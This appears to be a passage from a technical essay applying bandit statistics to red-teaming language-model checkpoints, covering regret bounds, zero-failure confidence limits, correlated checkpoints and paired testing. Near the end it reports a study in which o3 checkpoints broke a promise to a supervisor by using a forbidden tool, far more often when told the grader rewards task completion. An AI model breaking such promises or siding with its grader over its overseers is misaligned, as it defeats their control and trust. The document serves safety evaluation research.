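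Like the logarithmic bound, this argument works when tests have prices if we use shares of money instead of shares of tests. In the example with prices, B gets at least a sixth of any budget up to about 900 units, and C at least a sixth of any budget up to about 200.

The early phase lasts longer with more checkpoints, because each one gets fewer tests. Another theorem by Garivier and colleagues covers all the inferior checkpoints together. Suppose one checkpoint fails at a rate of 0.006 and 29 others at 0.002. For budgets up to about 2,070 tests, any policy that meets the theorem's mild symmetry conditions must spend at least 48% of its tests on the inferior checkpoints, and so misses at least 32% of the available failures.

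Their simulations agree with these results. In one, Thompson sampling chose among seven arms with success rates between 0.043 and 0.05. The single-arm theorem covers the first 231 rounds, and the collective theorem covers the first 1,619. The worst arm received between half of an equal share and a full equal share of the early tests, and this phase seemed to last longer than the theorem guarantees.

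In the simulation where regret stayed far below the formula, the six arms had success rates of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, which give a coefficient of about 16.3. The formula therefore exceeds the expected number of successes from always playing the best arm until about 2,550 rounds, even though that arm succeeds eight times as often as checkpoint B fails.

Garivier and colleagues describe three phases. A policy first samples all arms about equally, then begins to detect differences between them, and finally samples the inferior arms only often enough to confirm that they are inferior. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, which they warn may often be out of reach in applications, especially with many arms. The developer's 10,000 units are well past the point where the early guarantees end, but far below the 57,500 at which the formula drops below the worst possible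 loss.

We can still derive a small guarantee for this middle phase. A policy such as KL-UCB chooses tests without regard to the total budget, so its early losses remain part of its regret. With the version for prices, this gives a minimum regret of about a quarter of a failure at 10,000 units, compared with 97 from the logarithmic formula. The earlier rough calculation for the price-adjusted index gave about 7. Neither bound is therefore a useful estimate of what a good policy loses at this budget.

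### When no test has failed

Suppose the developer has tested all three checkpoints and found nothing. Every estimated failure rate is zero, and the evidence per test against a rate q is kl(0, q) = −ln(1 − q), or about q. After N_i safe tests on a checkpoint, the evidence against q reaches the KL-UCB threshold, ln t, when q is about ln t/N_i. Dividing this index by the price gives

price-adjusted index ≈ ln t / (c_i × N_i)

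The denominator is the money spent on the checkpoint so far. Since ln t is the same for every checkpoint, the policy always tests the one on which it has spent the least, and so spends equal amounts on each. In the example, if the policy spent 3,000 units without finding a failure, it would run 1,000 tests on A, 500 on B and 1,000 on C.

Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, proved that ranking arms by the KL-UCB index divided by cost is optimal in the long run in a related problem, where each round has its own budget, which can pay for several arms, and the policy has to stay within it only on average. They proved the same for a version of Thompson sampling that divides each random draw by the cost. Without failures, that version tends towards equal spending too, because a checkpoint on which the developer has spent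 less tends to get higher draws.

The first failure ends the equal division. If it occurs on A after those 3,000 units, A's index rises from 0.0078 to 0.0112. Unless A fails again, the policy then runs about 430 more tests on A before returning to the others.

A long run without failures would be surprising at the example's failure rates but not at much lower ones. If every rate were ten times lower, splitting 10,000 units equally among the checkpoints would find three failures on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. If they were a hundred times lower, that chance would be 74%.

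If the failure rate is p, the probability of n safe tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about ln 20/n, or 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The index above has the same form with ln t in place of ln 20, so its confidence level rises as testing continues.

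The rule remains valid when a bandit policy chooses the number of tests. A limit of 3/n is wrong only if the true rate p is higher, which means the checkpoint has passed its first 3/p tests without a failure. The probability of this is at most 5%, however the policy decides when to continue. The 5% applies to each checkpoint separately, so to be 95% sure that all three limits are correct, the developer can use (ln 60)/n, or about 4.1/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats a similar problem with many possible outcomes, and gives limits on the probability of the most likely outcome that has not yet appeared.

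Equal spending also makes safety comparisons misleading. After 1,000 tests on A and 500 on B, the limits on their failure rates are 0.3% and 0.6%. B seems less safe only because the same money bought half as many tests. Equally strict limits require equal numbers of tests, and the same 3,000 units would cover 666 on each.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes all of them has a failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that fails once in a thousand tests would still have a 59% chance of passing them all. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 3,000 prompts.

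Kaur also compares a perfect record with a single failure as evidence of whether a model fails once in a thousand tests or once in two thousand. A perfect record on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. As failures become rarer, the first factor approaches one, so a perfect record provides almost no evidence, and the second approaches two whatever the size of the benchmark. At a rate of 1%, though, the perfect record is the stronger evidence, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average in 520 prompts.

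All these limits assume independent tests. Benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. If families have 25 members and the correlation within each is 0.1, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

An expert who adapts each attempt to the last one has likewise run a single test, however many prompts it took. Such a test can still be good value. Kaur imagines a campaign that elicits unsafe behaviour 90% of the time from an unsafe model but only 10% of the time from a safe one. If one such campaign elicits none, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, when the prompts are again used to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand. At 20 cents each,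 those prompts would cost $880. The percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

A limit also covers only the failures that the tests can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report of none. For red-teaming, this means checking both the prompts and the classifier that labels the results. If the classifier misses half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one.

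### If the safest checkpoint never fails

So far, the best checkpoint has been the one that produces the most failures for the money. Suppose instead that failures do harm and the developer wants as few as possible, for example because staff use one of the checkpoints while testing continues. C is then the best checkpoint, and regret is the number of failures beyond those C would have produced in the same number of tests.

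The lower bound has the same form as before, with C's failure rate as the target:

failures lost per unit of ln T = (p_i − p_C) / kl(p_i, p_C)

With C's failure rate at 0.002, A and B together contribute about 4.1 failures per unit of ln T. At a rate of 0.0001, they would contribute about 0.7. If C never fails, the divergence is infinite and the logarithmic term disappears. A single failure on A then rules out a rate of zero for A. The altered case in the proof also cannot exist, because it needs a checkpoint with a lower failure rate than C.

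A version of KL-UCB for this aim would always test the checkpoint with the lowest plausible failure rate. That rate is zero for a checkpoint without failures and stays above zero after one failure. The policy therefore permanently stops testing A and B after their first failures, so its regret is at most two failures, however long it runs.

*Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) finds a similar loss in a problem with an unlimited supply of arms, where the player also wants the lowest rate. The player can reject an arm only after it produces a non-zero result, so with yes-or-no outcomes the player incurs one failure for each rejected arm, whatever that arm's rate.

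Low regret does not prove that C is perfectly safe. After 9,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 0.033%. If C failed on average once in 100,000 tests, it would have a 91% chance of passing all 9,000 and would still fail about ten times in a million uses. More tests lower the limit, but it never reaches zero. The policy can choose C without establishing that its failure rate is exactly zero, but a developer would have to establish this to claim that C never fails.

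### Naming the best arm with a chosen confidence

Showing that C is safer than A is a different task, and it takes a finite number of tests. Researchers call it best-arm identification with fixed confidence. The tester chooses an acceptable probability of error, δ, and samples until the evidence is strong enough to name the best arm. For any method that keeps to this probability whatever the true rates are, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the lower bound

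expected number of tests ≥ ln(1/(2.4 × δ)) / V

where V is the average evidence per test against the most plausible alternative answer, if the tester divides the tests in the best possible way.

We apply this to A and C with δ = 5%, using the small-rate approximation. If C never fails, V is A's failure rate divided by e, and the bound is about 1,440 tests, with 37% of them on A. If C's failure rate is 0.002, the bound is about 12,400 tests, more than the developer can run on its whole budget. If both rates were ten times lower than in this second case, the bound would be about 124,000 tests.

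Bhattacharjee and colleagues build on the Track-and-Stop algorithm to come close to the bound. The algorithm repeatedly estimates each arm's distribution of results, calculates the best division of tests for those estimates, and samples accordingly until the evidence exceeds a threshold. The calculation is slow, and when events are rare, most repetitions follow batches with few or no events. Their version calculates the division with the Poisson approximation but still uses the exact divergence to decide when to stop, so it keeps the guarantee on errors.

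They compared the two versions in four simulated problems with three to five arms and a 1% probability of error. They report that the new version was 6 to 12 times faster and needed 1% to 13% more samples, though the speedup in one problem works out to nearly 15 times.

The approximation is a poor trade for language models. In one five-armed problem, it saved 26 minutes of computing but used about 190,000 more samples. If each sample were a red-teaming test costing 20 cents, the extra samples would cost $38,000. The exact calculation is also much simpler for yes-or-no results than for the graded rewards in the simulations, so a developer who only counts failures has little reason to approximate it.

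Their analysis of how to divide the tests is more useful, particularly for severity scores. They assume that rarer rewards are larger, so that all arms have similar averages. Apart from the best two, each arm needs only enough tests to produce a few non-zero results on average. An arm that produces a non-zero result once in 10,000 tests may therefore need about a hundred times as many tests as one that does so once in 100, so the arms with the rarest rewards determine the total number of tests.

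## What does shared training data do to the bound?

The policies so far estimate each checkpoint's failure rate only from tests on that checkpoint. But checkpoints from one training run share nearly all their training data, so their failure rates may be close, in which case a developer who tests one learns something about the others. They may also fail on the same prompts. Neither effect implies the other, because two checkpoints can fail equally often on different prompts, and one can fail on every prompt where the other fails and on many more.

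Closely related failure rates lower the logarithmic bound if the developer knows in advance how close they are. Overlapping failures don't change the bound unless the developer runs the same prompt on more than one checkpoint.

### Learning about a checkpoint from its sister

Suppose every test uses one unit of the budget and the developer has A, C and a new checkpoint D, saved shortly after C. A's failure rate is 0.004, and C and D both fail at a rate of 0.002. If the three are unrelated, Lai and Robbins's formula requires about 1,620 tests each on C and D per unit of ln T, and the coefficient is about 6.5 failures.

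Suppose the developer knows that the failure rates of C and D differ by at most 0.001. If C were the best checkpoint, with a rate just above 0.004, D's rate would have to be at least 0.003, so tests on D can help rule out C as the best. Each test on D contributes kl(0.002, 0.003), or about 0.00019, while a test on C contributes 0.00062.

Lai and T. L. Graves published a general bound for such problems in 1997. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, apply it to bandits with any known relation between the arms. We call a set of failure rates q confusing if

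- it is compatible with everything the developer knows in advance;
- it gives the best checkpoint its true rate;
- it makes another checkpoint the best.

Tests on the best checkpoint cannot rule out a confusing set, however many the developer runs, so the evidence has to come from the others. Let u_i be the number of tests on checkpoint i per unit of ln T. The Graves-Lai bound is the solution of this problem:

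minimise the sum over inferior checkpoints of (p* − p_i) × u_i

subject to the sum over inferior checkpoints of u_i × kl(p_i, q_i) ≥ 1, for every confusing set q

In words, the developer looks for the tests that add the least regret while supplying ln T of evidence against every confusing set. For any uniformly fast policy, regret divided by ln T is at least this minimum in the limit. The policy now needs to perform well only for failure rates consistent with the developer's prior knowledge.

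If the checkpoints are unrelated, one confusing set raises only C's rate, to just above the highest rate. The other terms in the constraint are then zero, which leaves u_C × kl(p_C, p*) ≥ 1. Sets that raise several rates at once are easier to rule out, so the same constraint for each inferior checkpoint gives Lai and Robbins's bound.

In the example, the hardest set to rule out for C puts C at 0.004 and D at 0.003, and the hardest for D is the reverse. The two constraints are

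0.00062 × u_C + 0.00019 × u_D ≥ 1

0.00019 × u_C + 0.00062 × u_D ≥ 1

The cheapest solution is about 1,240 tests on each, so the coefficient falls from 6.5 to 2 × 0.002 × 1,240, or about 5.0. The saving depends on how close the developer knows the two rates to be:

| Largest possible difference between C and D | Failures lost per unit of ln T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.0005 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 |
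| 0.0015 | 6.0 |
| 0.002 or more | 6.5 |

*Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (Degenne, Shao and Koolen, 2020) describes the optimisation as a game. The tester picks a checkpoint, an opponent picks a confusing set, and the tester's score is the evidence gained per failure lost. Here the opponent does best by making C the best checkpoint half the time and D the other half. Each test on C or D then gains about 0.0004 units of evidence on average and loses 0.002 failures, or 0.2 units per failure. The tester therefore loses about five failures per unit of evidence, which matches the coefficient.

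### Policies that use the relation

An ordinary index policy computes C's index from C's results alone, so it ignores what D's results reveal about C. Combes and his co-authors propose a different policy, OSSB, short for Optimal Sampling for Structured Bandits. It treats the current estimates as the true failure rates and solves the optimisation problem before every test. It then applies these rules:

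1. If every checkpoint has had the required number of tests, u_i × ln t plus a small margin, OSSB tests the checkpoint with the highest estimated failure rate.
2. If not, and one checkpoint has had very few tests, OSSB tests that one to improve its estimate.
3. Otherwise it tests the checkpoint that is furthest behind its required number.

Combes and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no results, the tester can bring OSSB's regret coefficient as close to the Graves-Lai bound as they like by reducing the margin in the first rule and the amount of extra testing in the second. The proof assumes that the best arm and the solution of the optimisation problem are both unique. Degenne and colleagues point out that these reductions also make the guarantee take effect later.

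OSSB would do badly at the developer's budget of 10,000 tests, for which the solution requires about 11,400 tests on each of C and D. Even if its estimates were exactly right, OSSB would not apply the first rule until about 25,000 tests. Until then it would test C and D almost exclusively, although A is the best checkpoint. Its regret at 10,000 tests would be close to 20 failures, the worst possible result, while dividing the tests equally would give a regret of only 13.

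The method Degenne et al. propose replaces the repeated optimisation with a learning rule that needs less computation and plays the game described above. In their experiments, its regret was close to UCB's at first, and it benefited from the known relation only later.

A simpler approach keeps KL-UCB but computes C's index from the test results for both C and D. The index becomes the highest failure rate for C that the combined results have not ruled out. After 1,000 tests on each checkpoint, with failures at exactly the true rates, this lowers C's index from 0.014 to about 0.0095. Regret at 10,000 tests then falls from about 9 failures to about 6, by the earlier rough calculation.

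That is a larger proportional saving than the bound suggests. At this budget the policy is still ruling out failure rates of around 0.008, and a difference of 0.001 between C and D matters less at that level than at 0.004. In the long run, though, this method may not be optimal. Combes and colleagues cite a proof that neither optimistic indices nor Thompson sampling can reach the Graves-Lai bound for every known relation, even in the relatively simple case where average rewards are linear. An optimistic policy can stop testing a clearly inferior checkpoint even if its results would be the most efficient source of evidence about another.

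### When the logarithm disappears

If no confusing set exists, the optimisation has no constraints, so its minimum is zero and the bound no longer requires regret to grow. A known upper limit on C's failure rate can have this effect. So can a known relation between C and the best checkpoint, because the policy learns the best checkpoint's rate anyway.

Suppose C is A after further safety training. The developer knows that C fails on at most half of the prompts that A fails on, and on at most one in a thousand of the prompts that A handles safely. If A's failure rate is 0.004, C's is at most 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.001 × 0.996, or about 0.003, so tests on A alone are enough to show that C is not the best checkpoint. The developer could not have ruled out C before testing A, though, because if A's failure rate were only 0.001, C's could be as high as 0.0015.

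Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms*, built a family of policies on limits of this kind. They call the limits pseudo-rewards. The pseudo-reward of C after a given result on A is an upper limit on C's average result when A has that result. Here it is 0.5 after a failure on A and 0.001 after a safe result. Before each test, the policy

1. picks out the checkpoints that have had at least an equal share of the tests, and finds the one among them with the highest estimated failure rate;
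2. averages the pseudo-rewards over the results of those checkpoints, and sets aside for this test any checkpoint whose average falls below that highest estimate;
3. applies an ordinary policy such as UCB, KL-UCB or Thompson sampling to the rest.

An arm is competitive if its average pseudo-reward, computed from the best arm's results, is at least as high as the best arm's average reward. Gupta and colleagues proved that their version of UCB tests competitive arms a multiple of ln T times, but other arms only a limited number of times, however large T becomes. They also proved that if the results of all the arms depend on one hidden random quantity, logarithmic regret is unavoidable whenever an inferior arm is competitive.

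A "limited" number of tests can still be very large. For A and C, the constant in the guarantee is more than two billion tests, partly because the proof uses Hoeffding-type bounds. The simulations are more encouraging. In one, the arms were 18 film genres, and pseudo-rewards were estimated from half of a public set of ratings. The new policies clearly beat UCB and Thompson sampling even after half of the pseudo-rewards were replaced with the highest possible rating.

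For rare failures, however, the pseudo-reward after a safe result has to be precise, because it applies to 99.6% of the tests on A. If C could fail on three in a thousand of the prompts that A handles safely, its average pseudo-reward would be 0.005, and C would be competitive. For C to be non-competitive, the pseudo-reward after a safe result has to be about 0.002 or lower. By the rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence requires running C on at least 1,500 prompts that A handles safely and seeing no failures.

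Checkpoints may also be related through their order in training. If the failure rate rises to a single peak during training and then falls, the problem is a unimodal bandit. Combes and colleagues report that only the neighbours of the best arm then contribute to the bound. For the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model, the sum would have at most two terms instead of 153.

### If the checkpoints are less alike than assumed

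The table above gives a coefficient of 3.2 if C and D have identical failure rates. A developer could reach it by testing only A and C and assuming that D fails as often as C. But if D's true failure rate is 0.006, D is the best checkpoint, and each test on A or C finds on average at least 0.002 fewer failures than a test on D would. Regret then grows linearly, to at least 20 failures after 10,000 tests and 2,000 after a million. More tests on A and C will not reveal the mistake, because their results are consistent with the assumption.

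Without the assumption, this is the earlier equal-price problem with D in place of B. The Lai and Robbins formula gives a regret of about 100 failures after a million tests.

Assuming that the rates differ by at most 0.001 seems safer than assuming they are equal, but if the limit is wrong, the same failure can happen after more tests. Once the results on C rule out rates above 0.003 for C, they also seem to rule out that D is better than A. A single-peak assumption fails in a similar way if there is a second, higher peak elsewhere in training.

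All of these policies are uniformly fast for the failure rates they allow, but they have no theoretical guarantee outside that set. OSSB has some protection because it occasionally tests every checkpoint and favours the one with the highest estimate, whether or not the estimates fit the assumption. Gupta and colleagues' pseudo-rewards can be much too high without doing harm, since the policy then behaves like an ordinary one, but a pseudo-reward that is too low can exclude the best arm. They therefore added a safety margin when they estimated pseudo-rewards for 50 films. A margin of 0.1 on the five-point rating scale left 6 films competitive, and a margin of 0.6 left 39.

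Checking the assumption takes about as many tests as doing without it. If D fails at a rate of 0.006, getting twenty-to-one evidence that its rate is above 0.003 takes about 2,600 tests on D. In the rough calculation for 10,000 tests, ordinary KL-UCB runs about 2,300 tests on D without assuming anything about C.

### Running the same prompt on two checkpoints

If the developer draws a new prompt at random for every test and runs it on a single checkpoint, the probability of any record of results depends only on the policy and each checkpoint's failure rate. That probability is the same whether A and C fail on the same prompts or on different ones. The proof of the lower bound compares the probabilities of such records, so overlapping failures don't change the bound. No policy can learn the amount of overlap from these tests either, which is why Gupta and colleagues assume that the pseudo-rewards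 come from earlier data.

In a paired test, the developer runs the same prompt on two checkpoints. If both fail or both respond safely, the difference between their failure counts doesn't change, so the developer can learn which one fails more often only from prompts on which they disagree.

How often they disagree depends on the overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that two models both fail. With ρ for the correlation between their results, it is

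P(both fail) = p_A × p_C + ρ × √(p_A × (1 − p_A)) × √(p_C × (1 − p_C))

This probability cannot exceed the lower of the two failure rates, whatever the correlation. A and C reach that limit if A fails on every prompt where C fails. The correlation between their failures is then about 0.71, the highest possible for these two rates.

We can add paired tests to the Graves-Lai problem as another option. A pair loses 0.002 failures, the same as a single test on C, because its other half is a test on the best checkpoint. If A and C fail independently, a pair also supplies the same evidence about C as a single test. If their failures overlap, it supplies more:

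| Share of C's failures on which A also fails | Only A fails, per 10,000 prompts | Only C fails, per 10,000 prompts | Failures lost per unit of ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent failures) | 40 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 100% (nested failures) | 20 | 0 | 1.3 |

In the nested case, the developer has to rule out that C fails as often as A, which would mean that C alone fails on as many prompts as A alone. This is hardest to rule out if both fail on 0.28% of prompts and each fails alone on 0.12%. Each pair provides about 0.00155 of evidence against that possibility, two and a half times as much as a separate test on C, so the developer needs about 650 pairs per unit of ln T instead of 1,620 separate tests. This reduction does not require knowing in advance that the failures are nested. A developer who did know that would not need to test C at all, because C could not fail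 more often than A.

Pairing helps at small budgets too. If the developer spends 10,000 tests on 5,000 pairs and the failures are nested, the checkpoints disagree on about 10 prompts, and only A fails on those. If the two failure rates were equal, the chance that all 10 disagreements would be failures of A would be one in 1,024. If the failures are independent, the expected result is 20 prompts where only A fails and 10 where only B fails, which shifts the odds against equal rates by a factor of only about 5.5.

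*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for ordinary benchmarks as well, calling it a "free" reduction in variance, since scores usually have some positive correlation even when the models are unrelated.

Pairing can also reduce the number of responses that need scoring. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of a small model with the model that training started from. They drew a response from the original model and reused it for the later checkpoint as often as the two models' probabilities allowed. Each checkpoint's responses still followed its own distribution, but many were now identical to the original model's, so their scores cancelled in the comparison. After 10 training steps, 60% to 80% of the distinct responses did not need scoring, but after 250 steps only about 6% could be skipped. In another experiment, sampling from the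 checkpoints independently saved almost no scoring.

Those savings apply only to measuring the difference between checkpoints. A developer who wants to collect failures, or to know how often each checkpoint fails, still has to score the responses the checkpoints share.

### How alike are related checkpoints?

The closest evidence on overlapping safety failures comes from small models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 25 mixtures of training data. For each mixture they took three models from separate pretraining runs, and gave each of these the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They ran 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times on each of the 150 resulting models and measured how often each prompt got past the model's refusals. They then calculated how strongly these rates were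 correlated across prompts:

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A prompt counted as reliably breaking a model if it succeeded at least nine times in ten. Sharing data made little difference by itself, but sharing a pretraining run made a large difference.

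The correlations are corrected for the randomness of individual responses, so two single responses to the same prompt would agree less often than the correlations imply. They also describe the pattern of failures across prompts, not the overall rate, so two models from one pretraining run can fail on nearly the same prompts and still have different failure rates. The order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19% of the variation in overall rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the data for 49%, all with wide margins of error. Chang and colleagues' largest models had only a billion parameters. The study also compared finished models, while a developer's checkpoints may differ in how much training they have had.

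In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four successive checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed it to finish a coding task.

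| What the documents claimed the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke the promise | Late checkpoint broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was worse in one condition and better in the other, so it would not have been safe to assume that later checkpoints fail either more or less often. On 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the trend was uncertain on some of them. When the documents put leadership, users and EU law in conflict, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. How similar two checkpoints are therefore depends on the test. Højmark and colleagues measured altered copies, so the percentages are not the original checkpoints' failure rates.

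Studies of different companies' models also find overlapping errors, but many of them measure how often models that miss the same question give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no safety test depends only on whether the models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

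How often all the models fail together can depend on the format of the test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. On open-ended questions they sometimes all failed together, several times more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap directly, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations to judge whether claims were true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At A's and C's failure rates, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that A fails on about half the prompts where C fails, as in the middle row of the paired-test table. But the classifiers made errors far more often than these checkpoints fail, and the claims were not about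 safety.

This evidence suggests that models, especially those from the same pretraining run, will fail on some of the same prompts, but it doesn't support a numerical limit such as 0.001 on the difference between two failure rates. A developer can benefit from the overlap without assuming how large it is. Whenever the policy calls for a test on C, the developer can reuse that prompt for the next test on A.

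## What if the aim is to choose a checkpoint, or to find new kinds of failure?

The policies described so far try to find as many failures as possible. A developer may instead want to release the safest checkpoint, or to find as many different kinds of failure as possible. Both aims need different measures of success, and often a different division of the budget.

### Judging only the final choice

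For a release decision, simple regret is the failure rate of the checkpoint the developer picks minus the lowest failure rate available. It is zero for C, 0.002 for A and 0.004 for B. If the released model handled a million requests like those in the tests, picking A instead of C would cause about 2,000 extra failures.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors compare treatments for a severe disease, every patient's outcome counts, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company that tries several formulas for a cosmetic cream cares only about the quality of the formula it chooses to sell.

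At the original prices, a developer who spends the budget on 2,500 tests of each checkpoint and picks the one with the fewest failures is wrong about 10% of the time. Using the price-adjusted KL-UCB index, which is designed to collect failures, the developer would run about 4,700 tests on A, 1,600 on B and 2,100 on C. If we treat those numbers as fixed in advance, the chance of a wrong pick is about 9%. So at this budget, a developer can collect failures without making the release decision any worse.

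With ten times the budget, the index would run about 71,000 tests on A and only 8,700 on C. The chance of a wrong pick would then be about 3 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 100,000 if each checkpoint got 25,000 tests.

### Why low regret limits the final choice

Part of that difference arises because the index is designed to find A while the developer wants C. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two measures conflict even when both concern the same checkpoint. Suppose every test uses one unit of the budget, and a tester collects failures and then names the checkpoint that fails most often, which is B. Let R be the largest regret the policy can have after T tests at the rates used in the proof.

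The proof uses runs in which B and C, the best and worst checkpoints for this purpose, never fail. Swapping their failure rates would leave the results of these runs looking the same, so the tester can't tell the two checkpoints apart. In at least one of the two arrangements, the tester therefore names B's rate correctly at most half the time.

Such runs are not very rare if the policy has low regret. If B never failed, A would be the best checkpoint, and each test on B would lose 0.004 failures. The policy could therefore run at most R/0.004 tests on B on average and, by the same reasoning, at most R/0.002 on C. The probability that B, with its true rate of 0.006, produces no failure in that many tests is about e^(−1.5 × R). For C it is about e^(−R). Multiplying the two by half the smallest gap gives

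simple regret ≥ 0.001 × e^(−2.5 × R)

for at least one way of assigning the three failure rates to the three checkpoints. The theorem has to allow for reassignment because a tester who always names B would be right by luck. It covers any three or more yes-or-no arms with different rates below 1, with another constant in place of 2.5.

If R grows like ln T, the right-hand side falls only like a power of T. Equal division does better in the long run because its probability of error falls exponentially in T. The paper's guarantee is weak for rare failures because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. By that guarantee, when the gap is 0.002, reducing the probability of error by a factor of e takes 250,000 tests on each checkpoint. For A and C, it actually takes about 2,900.

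If we consider only A and C, the probability that a bad start leads KL-UCB to neglect A is, as before, roughly 1/T². With equal division, the probability that C ends up with more failures than A falls roughly as e^(−0.00017 × T). The second probability becomes smaller only at about 140,000 tests, when both are around one in 20 billion. Bubeck and colleagues had the same difficulty in their simulations, because simple regret is usually too small to measure at budgets large enough for equal division to do better.

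At moderate budgets they found the opposite order, particularly with many arms. In simulations with 20 yes-or-no arms, policies based on UCB had lower simple regret than equal division once the budget was no longer very small. Equal division spreads the tests too thinly. With the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model and 10,000 tests, each checkpoint would get 65 tests, and one with A's failure rate would produce only a quarter of a failure on average. UCB soon concentrates the tests on the arms that look promising. In these experiments, choosing the arm with the highest observed average also worked better than choosing the one with the most tests.

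Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, put explicit constants on the conflict for a fixed number of tests. If an algorithm keeps its probability of error below e^(−φ)/4 on every problem with K arms, gaps of at least Δ and variances of at most V, then on some such problem

regret ≥ φ × (K − 1) × V / (2 × Δ)

With three arms, a gap of 0.002 and a variance of 0.006, this bound is 3 × φ. An error probability of 1% therefore requires a regret of at least 9.7 failures on some problem, and an error probability of 0.01% requires at least 23.5. If φ grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

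### No best method for a fixed budget

In best-arm identification with a fixed budget, only the probability of a wrong choice matters, not how bad the choice is. This probability usually falls roughly like e^(−g × T), where g is called the error exponent. For A and C with equal division, g is about 0.00017, so each tenfold reduction in the probability of error takes about 13,400 more tests.

A natural benchmark is the static oracle, which uses the true rates to fix in advance the proportions of tests that maximize g. It must still choose an arm based on the test results. For A and C, the oracle would run 53% of the tests on A, which raises the exponent by only 0.3% over equal division. With many unequal arms, its advantage can be much larger.

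Adaptive algorithms can learn the rates as they go, so one might hope that a single algorithm would match the oracle everywhere. Researchers express this as the question of whether the problem has a complexity. A complexity is a formula that gives an exponent for every set of rates and meets two conditions:

- no algorithm has a higher exponent at any set of rates;
- one algorithm reaches the formula's exponent at all of them.

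Lai and Robbins's coefficient plays this part for regret. Best-arm identification with fixed confidence also has a complexity, which Track-and-Stop reaches.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, settled most of the question of whether a complexity exists for fixed budgets. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier had shown in 2016 that one exists for two arms with normally distributed results, where the best division of the budget depends only on the variances. Rémy Degenne proved in 2023 that none exists for two arms with yes-or-no results, or for at least e^(80/3) arms (about 380 billion) with normal results and a variance of 1. Goldberger proved that none exists for three or more arms with a wide class of distributions, including yes-or-no results.

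The first condition means that any complexity must be at least as high as the static oracle's exponent, so it is enough to show that no algorithm matches the oracle at every set of rates. Goldberger's proof starts with normally distributed results. Suppose there are three arms, and arm 1 has the best observed average, arm 2 a slightly worse one and arm 3 a far worse one. If these were the true averages, an algorithm whose error tends to zero would have to name arm 1. But arm 2 could really be well ahead of arm 1, or arm 3 could be far ahead of both.

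Only tests on arms 1 and 2 provide evidence against the first possibility, and only tests on arm 3 provide evidence against the second. Let w be the share of tests that the algorithm runs on arm 3 when the results look like this. Goldberger chooses the distances between the arms so that, as they grow, the algorithm's exponent is at most

- (1 − w) times the oracle's if arm 2 is really the best;
- 5.83 × w times the oracle's if arm 3 is really the best.

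The second multiple is larger because the oracle must also test the other two arms in that case. The algorithm has to use the same w in both cases because the results look the same. The best compromise is w = 14.6%, which makes both multiples 85.4%. In the long run, the algorithm therefore needs about 17% more tests than the oracle to reach the same error for at least one set of averages.

Every further arm adds another possibility that needs its own tests. With K arms, the shortfall factor is at least

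1 + the sum of 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² for j from 3 to K

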